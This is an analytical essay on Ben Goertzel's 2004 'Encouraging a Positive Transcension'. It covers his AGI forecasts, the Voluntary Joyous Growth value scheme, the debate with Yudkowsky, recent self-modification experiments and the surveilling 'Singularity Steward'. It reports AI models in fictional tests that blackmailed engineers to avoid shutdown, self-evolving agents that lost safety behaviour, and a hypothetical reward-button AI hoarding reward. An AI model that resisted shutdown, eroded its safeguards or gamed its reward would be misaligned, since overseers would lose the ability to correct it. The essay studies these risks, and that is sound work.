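# Ben Goertzel's "Encouraging a Positive Transcension" (2004) and the AI Nanny

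## What the essay is and when it expected superintelligence

*Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) is an essay by the American computer scientist Ben Goertzel on how humanity should prepare for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in almost every intellectual field. Goertzel posted it on 17 February 2004 in *Dynamical Psychology*, an online journal on his own website. He considers two options. One is to build an AI around a few carefully chosen values (he proposes joy, growth and choice) and let it improve itself without limit. The other is to build a stable AI guardian, the "Singularity Steward", to hold back dangerous technology. In 2004 Goertzel tentatively favored the self-improving AI. By 2011 he saw the guardian more favorably and called it an "AI Nanny".

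Goertzel's field is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can, unlike "narrow" AI, which does one kind of job, such as spotting fraud. He popularized the term "artificial general intelligence", but later discovered that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, according to TechRadar. Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics in 1990, then founded an AI company called Webmind, and from 2001 worked on a system named Novamente.

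In a talk, Goertzel (2007) described Novamente as a large program, perhaps 40 percent complete. It had been a spare-time project for years and had only just gained three full-time staff. Its design had many processes, including logical inference and the forming of new concepts, all working on one shared store of knowledge. Its designers meant to raise it like a baby. The program controlled a figure in a simulated 3D world, where a human teacher played fetch with it and hid objects to test whether it kept track of them. Customers such as the US National Institutes of Health paid for parts of the software, but none wanted to fund a machine that could reflect on itself.

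Much of the essay began as arguments on SL4, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's email list. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel remembers SL4 as an extremist offshoot of the Extropy list, where enthusiasts of the late 1990s discussed topics such as life extension and mind uploading. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", and the list was for people whom no idea about the future could shock. Perhaps a tenth of the Extropy crowd, including Goertzel and Yudkowsky, thought it obvious that human intelligence is nowhere near the physical maximum. The two disagreed about what to do about it, and Yudkowsky once gave a talk at Webmind urging the staff to stop.

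The essay includes material from these exchanges. On 3 February 2004, two weeks before it appeared, Rafal Smigrodzki (2004) quoted Goertzel's distinction between specific moral rules, the systems that generate them, and abstract principles about what is desirable. In the same post, headed *RE: Ethical theories*, Smigrodzki offered his own way of judging ethical systems. Goertzel put both into the essay, along with objections from Yudkowsky and others who had read earlier drafts.

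### Singularity and Transcension

Goertzel credits the idea of a technological "Singularity" to the writer Vernor Vinge and splits it into two parts, one of which is about speed. Technical progress is accelerating, so at some point the next radical invention will arrive before people have worked out how to use the last. AIs will eventually do most of the inventing, and new technologies will appear daily or hourly. Yudkowsky held a more extreme version, in which an AI goes from near-human to superhuman intelligence within hours or minutes through self-modification, meaning that it rewrites its own program, possibly many times, to become more capable. Goertzel reports this "hard takeoff" without adopting it.

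The other part is about experience. Language, civilisation and rational thought once changed what it was like to be a human animal, and Goertzel sees no reason to think that process ends with the modern human mind. Technology could bring about another change of that size much sooner than evolution, which might need millions of years.

Goertzel prefers the broader term "Transcension" to "Singularity" because he cares more about the change itself than its speed. A Transcension is a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind brought about by technology, at any pace. He borrowed the word from a novel by Damien Broderick and from the futurist John Smart. Every Singularity is a Transcension, but a Transcension could also follow from linear or even logarithmic progress. A quantity that grows logarithmically eventually passes any fixed level, even though its growth keeps slowing. The argument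 would fail if progress had a ceiling below the level required for a Transcension.

I think the essay depends on timing more than Goertzel suggests, or at least its plan does more than its ethics. He concedes that nobody needs to worry today about a Transcension 10,000 years away. His practical advice also includes speeding up AI research so that people don't get hold of other dangerous technologies first.

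Goertzel makes two main assumptions. The first is that scientific and technical progress will keep accelerating. The second is that sufficiently advanced science will produce "radical futurist" technologies, by which he means AGI, life-extending drugs, wildly novel engineered organisms, and molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule with tiny machines). He thinks both assumptions are highly likely, but he acknowledges that unknown physical limits might rule the technologies out, or that humanity might knock itself back to the Stone Age.

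He then asks whether anything people do now will affect what comes after, and lists three possibilities:

1. Many different end states are possible, and present choices help to decide which one comes about.
2. Mind and reality will settle into the same basic state whatever anyone does. Goertzel calls such a state an attractor, a pattern that a changing system tends to settle into from many different starting points.
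3. Humans will enter a realm that plenty of other minds already occupy, and the manner of their arrival will make no real difference to it.

Goertzel had no idea how to assign probabilities to these possibilities. If the end state is fixed, or already inhabited, the only ethical question is whether it would be better than carrying on without a Transcension, and people should seek or avoid it accordingly. Trying to steer the Transcension makes sense only if different paths lead to different end states. Goertzel says he will discuss how to encourage a good outcome if "Option 3" holds, but he evidently means the first item on his list.

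He never argues that the first possibility is true. He has also remained drawn to the idea that different starting points lead to the same outcome. He tells Shapira that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even from a nasty start, but that he has tried to convince himself of this and not quite succeeded.

### What the essay forecasts

The essay gives no date for superintelligence, so no particular year could prove its predictions wrong. Goertzel calls a Singularity "extremely likely" and says the change may well come sooner rather than later. He also thinks humans' reign as "Kings of the Earth" is almost inevitably ending, unless they destroy themselves or their technology first.

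Goertzel expected AGI to be the main driver of the Transcension, because AGI would be making the other inventions. He thought that if molecular nanotechnology came first, people would use it to build extremely powerful computers, which would soon run an AGI. If biology advanced faster, a detailed understanding of the brain would let researchers copy human intelligence in software and then improve on the copy. He suspected that either technology would produce AGI before it could set off a Singularity on its own, though he added that he could be wrong.

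AI has advanced enormously on conventional chips, while nobody has built the molecular machines Goertzel had in mind or run a human brain as software. So he looks right to have ranked AI ahead of the other two, and his reasoning about what would happen if AI lagged behind remains untested.

### The dated forecasts

Goertzel began giving dates soon after the essay. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", with the proviso that people really tried. His talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference on the subject, was titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". The New Atlantis (2009), covering the 2009 summit, reported him saying that he had just seven years left. All three imply 2016. Taken literally, the title of his 2014 book, *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*, moves the date to 2024.

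The Singularity did not come in 2016 or 2024. The proviso could excuse the forecast, since nobody made the concerted effort Goertzel wanted, at least not on designs like his. But a forecast that depends on such an effort is hard to distinguish from an appeal for funds. According to The New Atlantis, he closed the 2009 talk by saying the work needed money and C++ programmers.

In the talk published in 2007, Goertzel gave a separate estimate for each route to AGI. He expected copying the brain to take until around 2040, because neuroscientists understood so little about higher thought. He thought computer science could quite possibly deliver powerful AGI by 2020, given a concerted and funded effort, though he admitted that part of the date's appeal was its "nice ring". Novamente itself might do it in five years if the money came and everything went right. Neither Novamente nor anyone else had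 built AGI by 2020, and it is too early to judge the 2040 estimate.

He was more accurate about how interest in the field would change. Goertzel (2007) estimated that of 2,000 people at an AI conference, perhaps 50 wanted to talk about human-level intelligence. He predicted a renaissance of such research within 5 to 15 years and thought one exciting announcement would be enough to start it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, near the end of that period, and what followed was much as he had described, though the technology was of a kind he had not been working on.

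Goertzel also went looking for other people's dates. In March 2009 he and two co-authors questioned 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference for AGI researchers in Washington. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, describe the group: eleven were in academia, six of them doctoral students, most of the rest worked in companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research. They estimated when AI would reach four milestones:

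- passing a Turing test, that is, conversing well enough to pass for a human
- solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild
- doing Nobel-quality science
- going beyond human level altogether

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Asking respondents to assume $100 billion in funding shifted the dates by only a few years. Some thought so much money would slow progress by drawing scholars into administration and crowding out dissenting views. Respondents agreed on little about the order of the milestones, except that superhuman AI would not come before the others. The researchers also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity was if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AGI to pass the test. Answers varied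 widely, and four respondents put the chance above 60 percent whoever the builder was.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel 2011), the journal version of the survey of 21 people, concludes only that human-level AI in the near term deserves serious consideration. That seems about right, given the small sample and AI Impacts' point that people who attend an AGI conference are likely to be optimists about AGI. The choice of respondents matters a lot. When a 2006 poll that Goertzel and colleagues cite put a similar question to academics who mostly did not work on AGI, 41 percent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent "never". When Goertzel and the writer James Barrat polled the AGI-11 conference, nearly half of the 60 who replied expected AGI before 2030, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*.

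With hindsight, the optimists were closer than the academics who said "never". AI passed the third-grade milestone long ago. One respondent had foreseen how, saying that progress in language processing might make it possible to pass the exam without producing anything as intelligent as a third-grader. The Turing test is harder to judge, because respondents did not all have the same version in mind. If today's models pass, they did so between the 10 percent and 50 percent dates, well within what the group allowed for. The scepticism about money now looks mistaken, because the strongest systems have come from companies that spend vast sums on computing.

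Goertzel's timeline had lengthened by the time he wrote *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011). He thought an AI Nanny could exist in "a couple decades if we really put our collective minds to it", and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. That points to about 2031, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Like his earlier forecast, it assumes a concerted effort.

His recent forecasts are nearer and less conditional. In Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027*, he names 2029 or 2030 as the most likely years for AGI, with 2027 as an early possibility. In the interview with Shapira he also gives 2029, the year the futurist Ray Kurzweil picked in 2005. His boldest forecast is in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026), published in January. His best guess there is 2027–28, and he considers a breakthrough during 2026 possible but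 not probable.

### Late 2026

Whether that last forecast was too cautious depends on the definition of AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, complained in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. If Huang and Brockman are right, AGI arrived six years after Goertzel's 2020 date and a year or two before his latest guess. Otherwise, his latest guess could still prove correct.

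Another of Goertzel's January predictions has already come true. He expected AI to contribute to famous unsolved problems in mathematics, possibly including progress on the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions (one since solved) that each carried a million-dollar prize. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. In VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Carl Franzen still judged that this was "not yet" a post-human Singularity, because human researchers set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results.

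That is close to the test Goertzel set in 2004, in which AIs do most technology development at a pace humans cannot follow. Parts of mathematics may now be moving that fast. VentureBeat lists the Riemann proof among several major results from a span of ten days. But people still direct the work, and Goertzel was writing about technology as a whole.

Goertzel did not foresee the kind of AI that leads the field in 2026. He expected AGI to come first from an integrative design like Novamente, which combines several hand-designed methods and has its goals written in explicitly. A strong majority at AGI-09 also favoured integrative designs. Today's leading systems are language models, neural networks that acquire most of their abilities through training on enormous amounts of text, followed by further training on tasks. Goertzel now says that nobody foresaw the pattern in which AI would reach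 human-level abilities. He doubts that making language models bigger will produce AGI, and he puts his hopes partly in his current project, Hyperon, which continues the integrative approach by combining neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning.

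## Joy, growth and choice as the values to give a superintelligence

Goertzel planned to write Novamente's goals in explicitly, so someone had to decide what they should be. He proposed a principle called Voluntary Joyous Growth, under which an AI would maximise happiness, growth and choice, weighing each against the others. He wanted a minimal list of values, abstract enough to guide minds quite unlike human ones. He arrived at these three by starting with happiness alone and fixing the problems he found.

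### Three values, added one at a time

Goertzel calls valuing happiness above everything else Cosmic Hedonism. Happiness has no settled definition, but he thinks working one out could be part of the AI's task. He worries about what would happen if the AI succeeded, because the happiest possible universe might be one unbroken wave of bliss with no thought, life or people left in it. He calls this problem the "universal orgasm".

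So Goertzel adds growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. This rules out static bliss, because new patterns have to keep appearing. But the combination, Joyous Growth, is dangerous for humans. People are far from maximally happy, and the matter and energy they use could support happier and more inventive minds. Goertzel accepts that a universe run on Joyous Growth would probably not keep the human race. An AI could follow the principle and painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds to make room for better ones.

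Goertzel adds choice to joy and growth to give the AI a reason to help a mind that wants to live rather than destroy it. He holds that sentient beings should be free to decide their own destiny, even if they choose misery or stagnation. He considered adding compassion as a fourth value but left it out because he expected a moderate amount to follow from the other three, since being good to others usually gets them to contribute to joy and growth.

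A penalty is weaker than a ban, though. Goertzel notes that nobody can always maximise two quantities at once, so in practice an AI would maximise a weighted average. He gives no weights, so the numbers below, for a superintelligence comparing two futures, are invented for illustration.

| Future | Happiness | Growth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Earth to humans | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Turn Earth into new minds | 9 | 9 | 2 |

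Suppose happiness and growth each get 40 percent of the weight and choice gets 20 percent. Leaving Earth alone then scores 5.0 and converting it scores 7.6, so the AI would convert it. If choice gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, leaving Earth alone scores higher, 6.5 to 5.5. The two options tie when choice gets about 42 percent. But even with choice at half the weight, converting Earth would score 11 if the AI later found a way to raise happiness and growth to 20 each. Unless choice carries all the weight, a large enough gain in happiness or growth can outweigh it.

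The example also assumes that the new minds' freedom adds little to the choice score. Goertzel doesn't make clear whether the AI should respect the choices of beings who already exist or increase the total amount of choosing in the universe. If the goal is to increase the total, billions of free new minds would raise the choice score too, and humans would lose most of their protection.

When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel favors the one whose choice will lead to greater universal happiness and growth. If humans want to keep the Earth and a superintelligence wants to rebuild it, both have made a choice, so happiness and growth decide the matter. The superintelligence will tend to win because it can produce far more of both, and it would probably also be the one estimating how much each choice would produce. Goertzel promises that human choices "will still be respected and figured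 into the equation", but this rule allows them to be overridden.

Goertzel considers a variant, Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism, in which minds get what they choose wherever possible, and joy and growth are used only to settle conflicts. He dislikes it because everyone might retreat forever into a private video game, unhappy and refusing to grow. The variant also would not save the humans in the dispute over Earth, because it still settles conflicts by joy and growth. Human Preservationism would save them, but it would also force people to stay human even if they all wanted to become something else. Goertzel knew of no serious transhumanist who held that view.

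Philip Sutton, who read a draft, wanted to add the preservation of what already exists. Goertzel called this value "Nostalgia" and replied that the universe probably has room for both old patterns and new ones, but that he would choose growth if it ever filled up.

Smigrodzki tried to avoid naming particular values. His rule was "Formulate rules which will be accepted". He argued that metaethics can predict what people will come to see as right, just as science predicts what will happen. A set of rules can fail because people reject it or because the people who follow it die out. Goertzel thought this came close to his own principle once he had filled in the details, because accepting rules requires minds that can choose, and choosing well requires growing knowledge. Smigrodzki then offered an even more abstract version, which required only that rules achieve their stated goals. Goertzel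 objected that a consistent psychopath could satisfy it.

### Would the values last?

An AI that keeps rewriting itself might discard whatever values it started with. Goertzel prefers Voluntary Joyous Growth partly because he expects it to last, and his argument has three premises:

1. A self-modifying AI is more likely to keep an abstract principle than a specific rule, such as "Don't kill humans", or a tangle of human intuitions.
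2. It is most likely to keep principles that are attractors in the universe at large, meaning patterns that many different complex systems settle into.
3. Joy, growth and choice are attractors of this kind.

Goertzel has a "strong feeling" that abstract principles last longer, but he says the behaviour of AI goals under repeated self-modification is "basically unknown". Goertzel (2002), an earlier essay on AI morality, gave a reason for this feeling. It argued that minds naturally put abstract concepts above concrete ones and let the abstract ones control the rest. He expected self-modification to overturn the arrangement if designers put a concrete value, such as kindness to humans, at the top. He admitted that this model of the mind was only a hypothesis.

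The same essay includes Yudkowsky's reply that an AI whose top goal is kindness to humans will judge each change by that goal, so it has a reason to reject changes that would weaken it. This reasoning applies equally well to specific and abstract goals. Yudkowsky thought the chance of failure was fairly low, while Goertzel thought it was extremely high but conceded that nobody had the mathematics to settle the question.

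Abstract principles have their own weakness, because their meaning can change while the words stay the same. A rule against killing humans leaves less room for this. Goertzel expects the meanings of joy, growth and choice to change, writing that they will begin with human meanings and then "gain other, related groundings". An AI could go on maximising "joy" long after the word had stopped referring to anything a person would recognise.

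The three values may also not last equally well. In 2002 Goertzel divided values into "Easy" ones, which a programmer can define mathematically, and "Hard" ones, which an AI must learn from experience. He classed creating new patterns as Easy and happiness as Hard, and he expected the Easy values to drift less. By that reasoning, growth should outlast joy, which could leave a universe full of new patterns that nobody enjoys.

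Goertzel's appeal to the universe at large is harder to defend. A pattern that is common among stars and species need not be stable in a program that, unlike them, can inspect and rewrite its own goals. Goertzel concedes that universal attractors may contradict one another, and leaves open whether the more powerful one prevails or the outcome is random.

Goertzel's evidence that joy, growth and choice are universal values is thin. For growth, he borrows a point from Jef Allbright, another SL4 member, that the universe itself grows, with patterns giving rise to more patterns. For choice, he points to evolution, which produced strong wills from weaker ones. For joy, he suggests that humans can feel more of it than trilobites or pigs, but evolution presumably deepened the capacity for suffering too. Goertzel admits that his principle suits modern urban American ethics better than the ethics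 of many other cultures, and that he is projecting his own culture onto the future, which makes it less likely that these values are universal.

Durability also can't distinguish good values from terrible ones. Goertzel says that a lust for power is simple and abstract, and that an AI that started with one would quite likely keep it. But his intuition is that few starting points lead to a "Megalomaniac AI", and that someone would probably have to program in the lust for power deliberately. This looks weaker if power is useful for almost any goal, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro later argued.

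### The dispute with Friendly AI

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to benefit humans and to keep doing so as it improves itself. He wanted it to be "humane", meaning that it would have the qualities people wish they had, such as compassion and a sense of fairness. He saw no reason to give it the human tendency toward tribalism.

Goertzel thought humaneness was hard to define, because different ways of adding up people's wishes might give different answers. He also distrusted what most people agree on. Most people believe in God and think it good that they do, so a humane AI might adopt the belief, which he considered ethically undesirable. He thought that asking what wiser humans would want would require defining "wiser" by a standard beyond anything humans are or wish to be.

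Yudkowsky read a draft and objected that Goertzel's summary didn't do his theory of Friendly AI justice. Goertzel accepted that he might not fully understand the theory. He directed these criticisms at a stand-in called "Humane AI" and allowed that Friendly AI might have answers to them. Later in the essay he was less cautious, writing that he strongly suspected no AI could both radically improve itself and keep humaneness as its principle.

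Three months later, Yudkowsky set out a new version of his goal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then Fred's "volition" in Yudkowsky's sense is for box B. An AI would similarly estimate what humanity would wish for if people "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed, and it would need more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something.

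This approach deals with the "wiser humans" problem by taking the standard of wisdom from people themselves. Asking what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser is circular, but you can ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then use that definition to ask again, and repeat until the answer stops changing. The approach also answers much of the complaint about God, because people who knew more would presumably give up belief in God if it is false.

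Programmers would still have to choose the starting procedure, and Yudkowsky concedes that different procedures might lead to different answers. He also calls it "a real possibility" that a selfish 80 percent of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. As a safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off, but could not edit the outcome.

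Yudkowsky was scathing about people who thought AI needed only "Four Great Moral Principles". He doesn't name Goertzel, who listed three, but the criticism applies to him too. Yudkowsky argues that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI with rough copies of ten would override all the others. He also complains that nobody with such a list asks what happens if it is wrong. Goertzel's plan calls for research and public discussion before anyone launches a self-improving AI, but he describes no way to correct the AI's principles afterwards.

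Goertzel had already offered a partial defence. He wrote that if a humane AI would make people happier, help them grow and be something they chose, an AI devoted to Voluntary Joyous Growth would build it anyway. This is true only if Voluntary Joyous Growth gives enough weight to human choice.

Neither Goertzel nor Yudkowsky showed that his preferred values would survive self-modification. Yudkowsky thought it was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" to keep a fixed goal through the process, but he left the technical side out of his essay. His proposal is also hard to place in Goertzel's scheme, because the instruction is short and abstract but refers to the contents of billions of minds, which are extremely messy.

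By October Goertzel was pessimistic about how much a superintelligence would care for humans. In *Universal Ethics*, Goertzel (2004) argued that patterns tend to perpetuate themselves, so minds favour other minds that share their patterns. He thought this explained why people feel more compassion for those who resemble them. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence very different from humans would tend to feel less compassion for them. He saw "little hope" that an AI of unbounded power would care more than slightly about preserving people. He also concluded that in a finite universe growth requires some old patterns to die. He suggested giving the AI so much room that a little compassion would be enough.

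Goertzel returned to the three values in a 2011 blog post, *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)*. Growth now meant turning present possibilities into future actualities, as when a seed becomes a plant. Choice meant selecting a few of the many possible futures and making them actual. He left joy undefined, writing "Joy just is." The new account explains how growth and choice fit together: growth produces forms and choice prunes them. But choice in this sense no longer protects anybody, because an AI that considers many futures and picks one that contains no humans has also made a choice.

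### Teaching values and building them in

Goertzel wanted to combine two methods of giving an AI its values. One is teaching. Its makers would program in some principles and then bring the AI up like a child, setting an example and scolding it when it behaved badly. Unlike parents, they could also inspect and alter its "brain". He thought a young AI could not learn from abstractions alone, so its teachers would need a specific ethical system that fitted the general principle.

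The other method is to build the values into the way the AI thinks. In Novamente, the process that formed new concepts could earn one reward for concepts with a lot of new pattern, which represented growth, and another for concepts that tended to make the system feel good when it thought about them, which represented joy. The process that drew logical inferences could likewise earn rewards for surprising conclusions and for those likely to be associated with the system's happiness. Choice was part of Novamente's structure, which consisted of many semi-autonomous agents that made their own decisions within limits. Goertzel hoped that any other principle would then seem unnatural to the system.

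The joy in this design, however, is Novamente's own, and the choices belong to its components, so a program could enjoy inventing concepts and let its parts act freely while ignoring every human on Earth. Goertzel had warned in 2002 that an AI might become superhuman without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy. He proposed letting teachers trigger the system's pleasure signal when it was around happy people. Yudkowsky warned that under a similar scheme, an AI built around a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its own reward.

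In 2004 Goertzel also suggested adding a "Universal Mind Simulator", with units for studying and simulating other minds. This would help an AI understand what people want, but it would not by itself make the AI care, since a skilled manipulator needs the same understanding.

### What experiments have found

Goertzel had a hunch that abstract principles would last as an AI modified itself, and he expected experiments on simple self-modifying AIs to support or refute it. Researchers have now run experiments close to the ones he had in mind.

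In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, then drafted, tested and adopted new versions until it chose to stop or reached a limit. In some of the 54 runs, the model's goal was to improve itself. In others it was to make itself happier, and in the rest the model had no assigned goal.

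Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most of every model's runs, and they persisted even in a run that reached 101 versions. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It kept abstract values and dropped the detailed instructions, much as Goertzel would have predicted.

Other results fit his argument less well. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version had included. Each model also tended to return to its own set of values. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap in values was 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between different models. If these values are attractors, they seem to depend partly on each model's training as well as on anything universal.

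Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the behaviour they produced. In blind comparisons of answers from before and after 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, the judge did not reliably prefer either version in any of the comparisons. If revisions change nothing, values can easily last through 100 of them.

The runs about happiness bear on Novamente's design because they suggest that a model pursuing its own joy can neglect the user it is supposed to serve. When models had to improve themselves, an average of 99 percent of their prompts mentioned the user. When they had to make themselves happier, only 31 percent did, although mentions of people in general held steady.

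Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, found evidence against the idea that abstract values last. They gave coding agents short statements of general values, such as openness to change, and had them improve programs over 15 rounds. The values were fixed in most of the experiments, but when the researchers let agents revise them while working on a programming-contest problem, most of the statements became highly specific to the task and tended to grow to several times their original length. This analysis was preliminary, and the agents were trying to raise a score. But a self-improving AI would probably be pursuing some goal too, and that pressure could turn its general principles into specific ones.

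Neither study let a model change its weights, the numbers inside it that store what it has learned. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) did retrain models, using data they had generated themselves. Safety declined in every model tested this way, and one agent that had avoided phishing websites lost that caution completely. These results show that values can erode, but not whether abstract values erode more slowly.

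Small changes can also add up, so the method in *SAHOO* (2026) compares each new version of a model with the original instead of the previous one. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), how well goals hold up over long sequences of updates remains an open question.

There is stronger evidence that teaching reasons works better than drilling examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied AI models that, when given fictional dilemmas, did things like blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. After the researchers trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on one test using such fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on stories of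 AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

That generalisation to new situations lends some support to Goertzel's preference for principles over rules. It doesn't show that principles would survive repeated self-modification, because Anthropic's researchers chose the training and Claude was not rewriting itself.

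A direct test would give abstract principles to one copy of a model and specific rules to another, let both retrain themselves many times, and compare their behavior. None of these studies did that. Goertzel thought even such experiments would have limited value, because a Transcension would make all earlier expectations obsolete.

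## The choice between a self-improving AI and an AI guardian

Goertzel thinks it would be unsafe not to build a self-modifying AI, even if nobody can know what values it will end up with, because other technologies are dangerous too. He expects molecular nanotechnology and genetic engineering to make it so easy for a moderately intelligent person to destroy all life on Earth that, quite possibly, somebody will.

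The argument holds even if few people are murderous. If a billion people had the means, and each independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of using them in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 63 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate why Goertzel worries about giving such tools to a species he calls "highly ethically variant".

### Six responses to the danger

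Goertzel lists six possible responses:

1. Renounce advanced technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in *Wired* in 2000.
2. Change human culture and psychology so that people feel less urge to destroy.
3. Develop technical and cultural safeguards against abuse.
4. Alter the human brain, genetically or directly, to weaken the destructive urge.
5. Build AGIs that are less destructively irrational than humans, and give them primary power over other radical technologies.
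6. Build AGIs that are smarter than humans but not bent on improving themselves, and have them keep people from being destructive or controlling dangerous technology.

He is highly sceptical of the first two, finds safeguards somewhat plausible and gives the last three the best odds.

Goertzel thought renunciation would fail because each step of progress brings benefits that most people won't give up, and a few abstainers can't change the course of technology. He thought Luddite terrorists were more likely to force renunciation on everyone by wrecking civilisation than humanity was to choose it. Many people do now want to hold back superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 open letter calling for a moratorium on it had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, though signing a letter is much easier than giving up a useful product.

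Goertzel, who grew up among Marxists, doubts that education or social engineering can perfect humanity. He thinks traits such as violence and paranoia come from human biology, so only changes to the genome or the brain would remove them. He can't tell whether making these changes is scientifically easier than building AGI. He expects so many people to oppose them that they would be very hard to spread, which is a strong objection to an option he has just placed in his top three.

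By contrast, a small group could build AGI, and it would affect the whole world even if most people disliked the idea. Goertzel treats this as a practical advantage, but it also means that a few people could decide for everyone, which becomes a problem later in the essay.

Safeguards work for nuclear weapons because fissile material is hard to get, but a single technology without such a bottleneck could kill everyone. Goertzel thinks safeguards would require a worldwide police state, and even then hackers and terrorists would develop countermeasures. He can imagine safeguards working only if a limited group kept the most advanced technology to itself and used it to monitor everyone else. He suspects the monitoring would need an AGI, which would turn the third response into the sixth.

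### The Singularity Steward

Goertzel calls the guardian AGI the "Singularity Steward". Its goal would be to keep the human condition roughly as it is, with local improvements such as less disease and starvation and longer lives. Goertzel first says it must be "significantly smarter than humans, at least in some ways", then that it should be a bit smarter but not too much. It would naturally depend on humans for its survival, and it would want more intelligence only if there were an external threat, such as an alien invasion.

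He says the Steward would only have to stop actions that put humanity's existence at risk, and need not control people's thoughts as the state does in George Orwell's *1984*. But he soon adds that it would search masses of surveillance data for people plotting against the established order. It might also work with human scientists to learn to scan brains worldwide in real time, looking for murderous thoughts and for thoughts about building molecular assemblers, self-modifying AIs or any mind that could compete with its own. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious AGI researchers. The danger leads Goertzel to these measures, because if one person can destroy the world quickly, it may be too late to intervene once that person acts.

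Goertzel thought the Steward would be much easier to build than a safe self-improving AI, because it only has to stay the same. Its designers would not need to predict how its goals would change over many rewrites. They could also give it specific rules, which he expected a self-modifying AI to discard.

The alien exception brings some of the difficulty back, because the Steward would need to be able to improve itself and judge when a threat justified it. The cap on its intelligence is also hard to reconcile with its job, since it would have to catch people who might be secretly building an AI as clever as itself. "The same" also needs a definition, because ending starvation and greatly extending life would change the human condition a good deal.

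The Steward could eventually allow a Transcension. Goertzel pairs it with Cautious Developmentalism, the principle that if things are basically good, people should keep them that way and explore changes only very cautiously. The Steward and selected scientists would study the relevant technologies slowly. Its hard-wired code would allow a move toward a Transcension only if the Steward and "the vast majority of human beings" agreed. A Steward designed to keep things as they are might never agree, and Goertzel doesn't say how large a majority of people he means or how anyone would measure it.

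He nevertheless thought life under a Steward could be a utopia. People might live in small city-states with others who shared their tastes, free from economic need and protected from attack. In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, robot guardians place infinite value on human happiness and none on human will. Goertzel thought a Steward could instead value free will at least as much as happiness, and overrule people only when their choices seemed likely to endanger humanity.

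In this society, growth could continue in harmless directions, such as music, art and mathematics. But mathematics now looks less harmless, and a Steward might have to monitor mathematicians too. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed a new attack, found by unreleased Claude models, on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

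Goertzel did not find the Steward very appealing, because it conflicted with his values of growth, choice and happiness. But he did not think the present was safe, because existing freedoms could allow mass destruction once technology had advanced slightly further.

### The Global Brain Mindplex

Goertzel sees politics as the main obstacle to this utopia. The most likely builder of a Steward is a power bloc that wants to use it for its own ends. The Steward's dependence on humans could make this worse, since whoever kept it running would have power over it.

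Goertzel sees two ways around the problem, and they could be combined. One is to make the world's culture and politics more rational and ethical. The other is for a fairly small group with good intentions to build the Steward first. This group could be an international team of scientists, or part of the United Nations or a national government.

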